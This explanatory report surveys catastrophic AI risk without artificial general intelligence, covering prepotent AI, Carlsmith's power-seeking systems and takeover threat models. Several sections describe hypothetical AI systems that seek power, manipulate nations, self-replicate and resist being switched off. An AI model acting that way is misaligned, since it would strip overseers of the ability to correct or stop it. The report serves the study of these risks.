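# Catastrophic AI risk without artificial general intelligence

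## What AGI, narrow AI and catastrophe mean

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes, or helps to cause, worldwide harm, with human extinction as the extreme case. Much of the writing on this risk starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the usual scenario, someone builds an AGI, it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and nobody can stop it. Fewer writers have examined whether AI could lead to catastrophe without AGI. Weaker systems might be enough, especially in large numbers, and so might the changes firms and governments make to themselves as they adopt AI.

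Whether the smaller body of work is right depends partly on what its terms mean, and people often use them to mean different things.

### Kinds of AI system

The term "AGI" began in technical papers, and its meaning has since shifted, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Published definitions measure different things, so one model could easily meet one and fail another. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that knew a great deal but needed a thousand times as much practice as a person would not meet this definition. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage instead proposed ten very different tasks and count success at eight as strong evidence of generality, however the system acquired its skill. Google DeepMind's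 *Levels of AGI* framework rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares these proposals and concludes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay in which Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind reserves the term for systems that reliably outdo large teams of specialists at tasks that take people years. In US official documents, the term can now have a broader meaning. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term keeps the old one's statutory meaning, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, so it could include a spam filter.

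A specialised or narrow system is capable in one domain and of little use outside it. Clear examples are AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at board games by learning from its own play, and software that designs proteins. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, whether or not it counts as AGI. The large language models behind today's chatbots are general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, offers the same models for professional documents, programming and operating a computer.

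The term "transformative AI", by contrast, classifies AI by its effect on the world. It usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't require a single system or a general one, so a few thousand specialised programs used across an economy could together be transformative. An AGI would not be transformative if its makers kept it switched off.

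### Kinds of catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, defining it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover extinction, but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

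A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale from which humanity could still recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at roughly several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. A pandemic that killed fifty million people but left farms, governments and universities working would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. People arguing about AI move too easily from one kind of risk to the other. Showing that a specialised system could help to kill millions falls far short of showing that it could end humanity's prospects.

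Andrew Critch, a researcher who has written about dangers from many interacting AI systems, prefers a narrower definition than Bostrom's. He reserves "existential risk" for extinction and calls the other large dangers "societal-scale risks". According to jbkjr's *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, his reason is that people can agree on what extinction is much more readily than on which futures are as bad as extinction. The choice matters more than usual for risk without AGI, because several of the proposed routes end with people alive but permanently without influence. Bostrom and Ord would call that outcome an existential catastrophe, while Critch would call it a societal-scale one. This report uses "existential" in Bostrom's broader sense and "extinction" where an argument is about extinction only.

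Ord also distinguishes a source of catastrophe from a risk factor, which is a condition that makes catastrophe more likely or makes people worse at responding to it. The standard example is war between great powers. Humanity might survive the war itself, but the war could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to pay for new and worse ones. AI could likewise be a major risk factor without directly causing a catastrophe.

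### Misuse, accident and structure

Until about 2019, most analysts classed AI dangers as either misuse or accidents. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when a fraudster fakes a voice. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes, and so direct policy towards the culprit or the faulty machine. They added a third category, structural risk, which comes from how a technology shapes the situation in which people act and how that situation shapes the technology.

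Their example of a technology changing the situation is Europe's railways in 1914. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. But on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to spread a war that few of them had wanted.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate influence in the other direction with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Commentators had initially blamed a brittle vision system, which would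 make the crash a plain accident, but better sensors would not have changed the engineers' reasons for switching off the brake.

The terms "misuse" and "accident" describe a case well if restraining one malicious person, or making one engineer more careful, would have substantially lowered the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the risk would stay about the same, because the next person in the same position would face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope can matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

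The boundaries between accident, misuse and structural risk are loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that structural causes also lie behind many accidents and misuses, so a separate class of structural risks can only mean the cases where those causes are especially important. Harm from negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places it between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as though no particular person or firm was at fault. His worry seems fair, and the three terms work best as questions to ask about a single event. At least two of them have informative answers for the Uber crash.

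### From superintelligence to weaker assumptions

Much of the early literature, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was about how to control hypothetical AI more capable than any that existed. Ord estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, would cause an existential catastrophe over the coming century.

From about 2018, several writers loosened different parts of the assumption. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the change. Eric Drexler replaced the single system with many interacting AI services. Paul Christiano and Joseph Carlsmith still worried about systems that seek power, but did not tie that worry to a specific level of intelligence or generality. Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues considered the weaknesses of societies as well as the hazards that strike them,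 and gave examples in which narrow AI could suffice. Critch and David Krueger proposed the term "prepotent AI" for AI technology that people could not stop and whose effects would be as large as humanity's own.

Of these accounts, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's focuses most on present-day AI. They hypothesize that AI already in use is a risk factor in Ord's sense: it raises the odds of catastrophe from sources such as nuclear war by shifting power between states, companies and citizens, and by damaging the information people rely on. They map causal paths, some of which may be very unlikely, without assuming any future capability. They acknowledge leaving out almost all of AI's benefits, so their paper cannot settle whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

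By 2025 the broader view was common. Chin examines six commonly discussed catastrophic risks, and only one, sudden loss of control, closely resembles the older story. Chin's survey of earlier work includes a classification of global catastrophic risks that begins with narrow AI, and a division between decisive risks and accumulative ones, which build up from smaller harms.

### Three claims in one phrase

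"Catastrophic risk without AGI" can stand for any of three claims, and writers do not always indicate which one they are defending.

- Never-AGI: nobody ever builds AGI, and an AI-related catastrophe happens anyway. Progress stalls, say, and decades later a sect uses a protein-design tool to make a pandemic virus.
- Before-AGI: the catastrophe comes first. Automated warning systems misread one another and set off a nuclear war while companies are still working towards AGI.
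- Bystander-AGI: AGI exists, but it is not what causes the catastrophe. Several laboratories run AGI systems on the day that a flaw in ordinary control software, shared by most of the world's power grids, causes a blackout lasting months.

The same mechanism can support all three claims, since the virus in the example would be as deadly in a world with AGI as in one without it, but each claim needs different additional evidence. Never-AGI requires AI progress to stop permanently short of AGI, and few people who work on the subject think that is likely. Before-AGI depends on dates, because the sooner AGI arrives, the less time remains for something else to go wrong first. Dates hardly matter for bystander-AGI, but someone has to show that the disaster would have happened without AGI, which is hard once AGI is involved in most things. Later sections state which claim their evidence bears on.

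### The dispute of 2026

People disagree on whether AGI exists. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He gave this as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said more bluntly that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observes that neither man named a definition or a test.

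ARC Prize did have a test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% through the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% through a harness that let it use OpenAI's own features for carrying its reasoning forward. With the second harness, at its highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and the environments have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also holds that a real AGI should manage the games through the Standard harness.

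Scores have since risen, and the argument has continued. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and recent models from Google and Anthropic at more than 97%. The same table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the newer figures may also come from the more generous interface. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, that he had completed with the company's model Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the proof had passed independent technical checks by 27 November, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, had not recognised it as solved. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun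 replied that no car yet has full, "level-5" autonomy, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. The same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he thinks it has not arrived.

Some forecasters have responded by using more specific terms. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi discusses systems that could fully automate AI research separately from systems that could do every digital task. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

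The unevenness LeCun complains about also blurs the old line between narrow and general AI. Today's leading models are not narrow, since one model can write software, draft contracts and prove theorems. But a model can be superhuman in one field and clumsy in another, and a particular use may depend on only one field. For someone planning a computer attack, a model that is excellent at finding security flaws but hopeless at running a household works as a very good specialised tool. Adding up abilities across different systems causes further confusion. One reply to LeCun was that self-driving cars already carry paying customers, but those cars run on specialised software and do no mathematics. AGI Society makes a similar point about a proposed proof of another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI attributed the proof to an unreleased internal model, so it is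 not evidence that Astra could have produced it.

The older distinction between near-term and long-term AI has also become less clear. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Seth Baum's definitions, in which near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra meets both definitions if Brockman is right.

If he is right that AGI arrived in September 2026, never-AGI is false, no future catastrophe can fall under before-AGI, and every future catastrophe that AGI does not cause falls under bystander-AGI. If ARC Prize's caution is right, all three claims remain open. The protein-design tool and the power grid are just as dangerous either way. For most of the mechanisms, it is therefore more useful to know what a particular system can do and what people have connected it to than whether anyone calls it AGI.

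## Whether generality is what makes a system dangerous

AGI is not strictly necessary for an AI catastrophe, because a simple program with control of nuclear missiles could kill millions of people. Nor is building AGI sufficient to cause one, since an AGI that its makers never switched on would do no harm. It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from generality, meaning the breadth of what a system can do, and how much from other properties such as speed, skill at one dangerous task or the ability to plan.

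Arguments that AGI would be sufficient for catastrophe tend to be underdeveloped. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* complains that authors often assert the step from AGI to catastrophe with little detail, pointing to advanced nanotechnology, repeated self-improvement or superhuman manipulation. A system that merely matched people at everything might have none of these abilities. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a more detailed argument, with six steps from the building of dangerous systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but he doesn't think each step guarantees the next. He gave a 65% chance that the systems he worries about would be possible and affordable by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then, or roughly 8% if such systems are possible and affordable. In 2022 he raised the 5% to more than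 10%, so a catastrophe could still be unlikely even if such systems exist.

### Prepotent AI

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) rebuts in detail the claim that catastrophic AI risk requires AGI. It defines prepotent AI by two conditions. First, deploying the technology must change the planet at least as significantly as everything humanity has done so far, including farming and industry. Second, the change must be impossible to stop or reverse, even if every living person agreed to try. A change that people could steer but not stop or reverse would still meet the second condition.

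Under the paper's definition, an AI system is any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate, so a million programs owned by rival firms could qualify. A system can also become prepotent after its release. In one of the paper's examples, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and a second group then publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The first system finds and uses the algorithm and becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent system by itself.

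The first condition on its own roughly defines transformative AI. Software that reorganised the world's factories would be transformative, but not prepotent if governments could still switch it off. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is much stricter. It requires an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Critch and Krueger accept that superintelligence could plausibly threaten human survival, but object that a system could do so without meeting much of this definition. They also object that Bostrom assumes something close to a rational agent when he argues that nobody could stop a superintelligence. They prefer to look for "minimum viable existential risks", and describe three capabilities that might each be enough.

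- Technological autonomy: the system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industrial specialists at new research. It could then build prepotent systems, or expand its own activities until people had as little say over them as animals have over human industry.
- Replication speed: the system copies itself and uses up physical resources faster than civilisation can respond.
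- Social acumen: the system manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's precedent is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's influential words during a time of political unrest.

Some of these capabilities are weaker evidence than others that catastrophe doesn't require AGI. A system that outperformed all the world's scientists and engineers would hardly be narrow, and by many definitions it would already exceed AGI. The social skill to influence whole nations probably requires broad knowledge too. Hitler's speeches show that words can do enormous damage, but a person wrote them, and he had the backing of a party and later a state.

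Replication speed shows more clearly that a system can be dangerous without being general. Critch and Krueger give the analogy of a virus, which can destroy a vastly larger organism as a side effect of taking its cells apart to make copies of itself. The virus isn't more intelligent than its host in any ordinary sense, but it only has to solve one specialised problem, which is getting past the immune system.

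The virus analogy shows that large-scale destruction does not require general intelligence, but it is less helpful on whether a machine could destroy a civilisation. A virus that kills a patient seldom kills the species. A computer worm can copy itself around the world in minutes, but it consumes computer time, and people can unplug computers. A machine that consumed the Earth's physical resources would need mines, power stations and chip factories, which people run for now. Catastrophe through self-replication therefore requires either a biological agent or an industry that works without people.

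### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger connect prepotence with extinction through what they call the Human Fragility Argument, since prepotence alone doesn't imply that anyone dies. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth enormously, and most enormous changes would remove something people need. Critch and Krueger compare this to an arbitrarily generated planet, which people could almost certainly not live on. Deploying a prepotent system with no effort to make it safe would therefore probably kill everyone.

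Suppose that human survival depends on ten conditions and that a great transformation has a 5% chance of upsetting each of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one condition fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each particular route to extinction is unlikely, as Critch and Krueger say, but extinction by some route is much more likely. If the chances were not independent, for example because one safety effort protected all ten conditions, the conditions would mostly hold or fail together, and the total could stay close to 5%.

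The larger gap is between the states the Earth could be in and the states AI would bring about. The share of possible states that are deadly is the probability of a deadly outcome only if every state is equally likely. If people could survive on only a thousand of a million possible future Earths, a random draw would be fatal 99.9% of the time. But a process that starts from the present Earth, and that people have designed, paid for and corrected, might lead to one of the survivable thousand nine times out of ten. The risk would then be 10%, with the same number of deadly Earths. Similarly, most arrangements of an aircraft's parts can't fly, but this is little evidence about whether the aircraft that leave a factory can.

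Critch and Krueger acknowledge the gap. They write that the danger depends on the distribution from which the technology comes, which in turn depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They decline to estimate either. They cite Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents as a reason for pessimism. It predicts catastrophic failures in complex, tightly coupled systems, where one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. They also cite more optimistic research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. Their conclusion also assumes no safety effort, and a real developer would probably make at least some.

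A more modest version of the argument is more convincing. Until now, the people who changed the planet also had to live on it, which gave them a reason to keep the air breathable, though they have still damaged the climate. A machine industry that needed no oxygen would lack even this restraint. In this version, the danger depends not on how many possible planets would be deadly, but on whether the machines still need people and how far people can still steer machines they can no longer stop.

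### Other ways to define a dangerous system

Carlsmith's criteria describe the system itself, not its effects on the Earth. He worries about systems that combine advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness, and calls them APS systems.

- Advanced capability: the system beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
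- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, meets this condition. A thermostat doesn't.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to work out what it would gain from power over people, or what would happen if someone tried to turn it off. AlphaGo fails here, because its model covers only the board.

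Carlsmith's capability threshold requires neither AGI nor a single machine, since many smaller systems working together can meet it. He admits that the threshold is low enough that some systems above it would threaten nobody. He has yet to see any threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists.

He insists on planning and awareness because a system that seeks power works against the people trying to correct it. Failures of other technologies, such as nuclear contamination, can be hard to clean up, but they don't actively oppose the cleanup. He finds it much harder to see why, without that opposition, people would fail to notice and correct a problem before it reached an existential scale.

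*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, objects that the usual concept of AGI ignores how other agents affect what a system can do and how it behaves. The paper proposes a measure called power-intelligence, which is an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. To be dangerous, a system needs both high power-intelligence and a relation to other agents that could give it an incentive to harm them. The paper examines relations such as competition and dependence. For example, a negotiating program might be harmless between two firms that each need what the other makes, but dangerous between two countries competing for one river.

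This places part of the danger outside the machine, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk does. It also makes the measure harder to apply, because someone has to decide which environments belong to the class, and a system might rank high in one class and low in another.

The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* is closer to Carlsmith. It recommends watching for strategically superhuman agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of leading executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting how people and groups will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adjusting the plan. Many human abilities are irrelevant to this, because an agent that can't solve a Rubik's Cube, for example, can pay or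 persuade someone who can. The essay predicts that existential risk from AI will begin no earlier than the first agents that match humans at strategy, and probably soon after that.

Commenters raised two objections. The first was that if AI tools also make people better strategists, the standard rises, and perhaps no agent ever reaches it. The author agreed that this was possible in principle, but expected AI agents to be able to copy most of the improvements. The second was that a clever agent on a laptop with hardly any money would be no threat. The author replied that an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act at that level. This answers the objection but makes the definition harder to apply before release, because a laboratory can test an agent's skill then but can't test the budget and permissions a customer will later give it.

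All of these criteria concern planning by the AI system itself, but people could do the planning instead. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own; its operators chose the target and spent years preparing the attack. An intelligence agency with much more capable software could work the same way. Officers would decide when to strike and when to hide, and the software would carry out intrusions and propaganda at a superhuman level. Together, the officers and the software would have all three of Carlsmith's properties, even if the software alone had only the first.

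A defender of Carlsmith can answer that this merely moves the agency from the software to the officers directing it. But that matters for prevention, because officers have to communicate and move money, which gives investigators something to find. Each officer can also direct only so many systems at once, and existing laws apply to them. A more serious doubt is whether the result would be existential. Tyrannies have usually ended with a death, a revolt or a lost war. A terrible dictatorship would permanently destroy humanity's prospects only if nobody could ever overthrow it, and capable software would only partly explain why nobody could.

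### One system under each definition

A hypothetical program breaks into computer networks better than any human team and copies itself to every machine it captures. It plans its own route through a network, but it has no model of people or politics and can't write a letter. An intelligence agency owns it and chooses its targets.

| Definition | Does the program meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | No | It does only one kind of work |
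| Prepotent AI | Probably not | The damage could be vast, but people could disconnect networks and rebuild them |
| Carlsmith's APS system | No | It is advanced at hacking and it plans, but it lacks strategic awareness |
| Dangerous AI in terms of power-intelligence | Unclear | It competes with defenders and has great influence inside networks, but little elsewhere |
| Strategically superhuman agent | No | It can't persuade anyone, form alliances or plan over years |
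| Advanced capability with human planning | Yes | The officers supply the strategy |

Only the last definition clearly covers a program that most governments would consider alarming. The program could come to meet some of the others without any change to its code. If water, food distribution and payments came to depend on networks that nobody could rebuild before supplies ran out, the program might do irreversible harm on the scale prepotence requires. If the agency connected the program to a language model that wrote its plans and persuasive letters, Carlsmith would assess the two together, and the pair might well be an APS system.

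### The case for keeping AGI as the target

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) makes a careful case for concentrating on AGI. He thinks the danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A highly skilled chess engine lacks generality, and a chatbot with broad abilities has little autonomy if a person checks its every answer. Aguirre thinks systems without all three properties can still transform medicine and science. They would be disruptive, but he expects governments to be able to manage their risks as they do those of other powerful technologies. He wants hard limits on the computing power used for AI, and strict liability for developers who combine all three properties, which would make them responsible for harm even if they weren't negligent.

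*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) analyses an agent in terms of its intelligence, its goals and its affordances, which are the means it has to act on the world. The paper argues that eliminating any one of these would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. Keeping a system narrow is one way to limit its intelligence.

Generality matters most when people try to stop the system. The intrusion program in the example fails once defenders repair the flaws it uses or pull out the cables. A general system with the same goal could bribe a technician, rent computers in another country or go to court. Defenders can also develop specific defences against specialised tools, such as a vaccine against a particular virus, but it is much harder to prepare for a system that might act in any field.

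Aguirre also connects generality with unpredictability. A top chess program makes moves that no human can foresee, but it only plays chess, whereas general-purpose models acquire abilities that their trainers neither predicted nor intended. *Where are the red lines for AI?* makes the same connection, and describes today's narrow systems as obviously not an existential threat yet. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow skill at making weapons or attacking computers is enough for disaster, but even this article concedes that loss of control does rely on AGI.

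Most of these points can be answered. The machine doesn't have to adapt by itself, since the officers in the example can change tactics whenever defenders do. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without any intelligence. A specialised defence also helps only if it is ready in time. A vaccine that arrives a year after an engineered virus can't save the people who died during that year. This last reply is strong for global catastrophe but weaker for existential catastrophe, because the survivors can still be vaccinated.

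Loss of control could come from a strategically superhuman agent that falls well short of what Aguirre calls full AGI. Such an agent would need broad skills, since nobody can run a coalition for years while knowing about only one subject. But full AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard that Aguirre points out no human meets. An agent could be poor at chemistry and geometry and still handle people well enough to prevent them from switching it off. A law that took effect only at full AGI could therefore come too late. The liability proposal in *Keep the Future Human* avoids this problem by covering advanced systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, without requiring them to master everything.

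The two sides are partly talking about different outcomes. There is a good case that generality is central to the risk of AI systems permanently escaping human control, but a much weaker case that it is central to the risk of somebody killing millions of people with a very capable tool. If it rests on single narrow systems, the argument that a catastrophe will arrive before AGI is therefore decent for global catastrophes but poor for existential ones. An existential catastrophe without AGI would more plausibly involve many systems at once, or a society that already depended on them.

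### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Some critics want less talk of both AGI and extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that regulators and researchers have limited attention, and that focusing on rogue superintelligence diverts it from surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects of AI on workers. They compare the case for making extinction risk a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, and they say people don't set priorities that way. They accept some research on extinction risk from AI but reject making it a global priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics.

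They also dispute the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants. They also argue that AI depends on people for energy, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and want to preserve humanity, at least until machines could run the whole economy, and people would have a chance to intervene at every step towards such an economy.

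The dependence argument is a good one against sudden extinction in the near future, but it weakens as automation spreads. The plants are an odd example, because if they could destroy most species without any intelligence, then a catastrophe doesn't require intelligence. Critch and Krueger argue something close to this with their virus. Richards and colleagues themselves consider it more likely that flawed, not-so-intelligent AI would kill millions by accident, for instance in an automated nuclear system. Their objection therefore mainly weakens the case for prioritizing superintelligence and hardly affects the case that catastrophe could happen without AGI.

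In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable proportion of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, which nobody can readily observe from outside. They recommend focusing less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in infrastructure, business and politics.

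The criticism of consciousness is fair, but it does not apply to Carlsmith or to Critch and Krueger, whose definitions don't mention inner experience. Bareis and co-authors also restricted their review to indexed journals, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their recommendation is compatible with the study of risk without AGI, since a researcher who followed it would examine power grids, banks and armies.

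### How researchers divided the probabilities

In 2020 it was already unusual for specialists to put most of their concern on a single superintelligent system. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 responded. The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how probable each of several explanations was:

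- a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world;
- developers accidentally train several systems to seek influence, and people lose all control over the future;
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence;
- AI makes a war between humans worse;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI;
- something else happens.

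The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. The means for the named scenarios were each between 15% and 18%. The means for war and misuse add up to about a third of the probability, and neither scenario has to involve AGI. Respondents disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one gave a probability of 70% or more. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since entering the field.

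The wording of the question makes the numbers hard to interpret. It counted any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided. A commenter pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The survey's designers had meant to include such cases but agreed that their instructions were unclear. The answers are also six years old and predate ChatGPT. Later surveys don't easily replace them. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked a much larger sample for the probability that AI causes human extinction, but we can't tell from one overall probability whether a respondent was thinking of AGI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention from harms AI already does, including discrimination and loss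 of privacy.

### What companies measure

AI companies have set their own safety thresholds for particular dangerous abilities without waiting for an agreed definition of AGI. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. The classification didn't depend on whether Astra counts as AGI. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company restricted the model's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

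Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed CB-2. A model can therefore be a serious concern in one category without reaching the threshold in another, and simply classifying it as AGI or not would hide that difference.

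Named abilities are easier to test than generality, and a company can choose safeguards to match them. Testing for them doesn't prove that generality is harmless, though. Astra is a general-purpose model, and much of its skill at attacking computers may come from its broad ability in programming and reasoning. Testing one model at a time can also miss what happens when customers connect it to other systems or supply the planning themselves. And a company's framework binds only that company, so a university laboratory that published a specialised program for designing viruses would not have to apply OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds.

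## Specialised capabilities in biology, chemistry and computer attack

A person who wants to start an epidemic or black out a country might need AI only for a skill they lack. Transformer predicts that, if progress stays as uneven as it has been, the first AI risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre at everything else. Whether that is right depends on how much of the work of harming millions of people AI can take over.

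### From intent to mass harm

A deliberate epidemic requires somebody to intend and attempt it, find a workable design, produce the agent and release it. Health services then have to fail to contain the outbreak. An attack on a power grid follows a similar sequence, which ends with the operators failing to restore the supply.

The expected number of disasters a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of passing each stage:

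expected events a year = attempts × chance of a workable design × chance of production × chance that release succeeds and containment fails

Each chance applies only to the attempts that got through the earlier stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 100 attempts a year and the three chances are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2. That gives 0.05 disasters a year, or an average of one every twenty years. If AI raises the chance of a workable design from 0.05 to 0.25, the rate rises to 0.25 disasters a year, or one every four years. If the disasters are independent, the chance of at least one in a decade rises from about 39% to about 92%.

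This calculation assumes that people who need AI's help to complete a design are as skilled in a laboratory as those who don't. They are probably less skilled. Suppose the five who needed no help each still have a 0.05 chance of production, but the twenty newcomers each have a chance of only 0.0025. The expected number of disasters is (5 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.0025) × 0.2, or 0.06 a year. AI has multiplied the number of workable designs by five but the number of disasters by only 1.2, because production was the newcomers' main obstacle.

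Help also makes little difference at a stage that was already easy. If an attacker already has an 80% chance of producing a workable design, perfect design software would raise it to 100%, making success at most 1.25 times as likely. Moderate help at every stage can have a large effect because the gains multiply. Doubling all three chances in the original example would make disasters eight times as frequent, at 0.4 a year.

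AI could also increase the number of attempts if it led more people to believe they could succeed. The formula counts an outbreak that kills ten people the same as one that kills ten million, so it needs a separate estimate of how bad each event would be.

### Models that design genomes, proteins and molecules

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers at first divided the risk between two kinds of AI. Chat models "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that used to require training. Biological models "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do things no expert could do before. A biological model learns from genetic sequences or protein structures and typically produces a sequence or a structure instead of a conversation.

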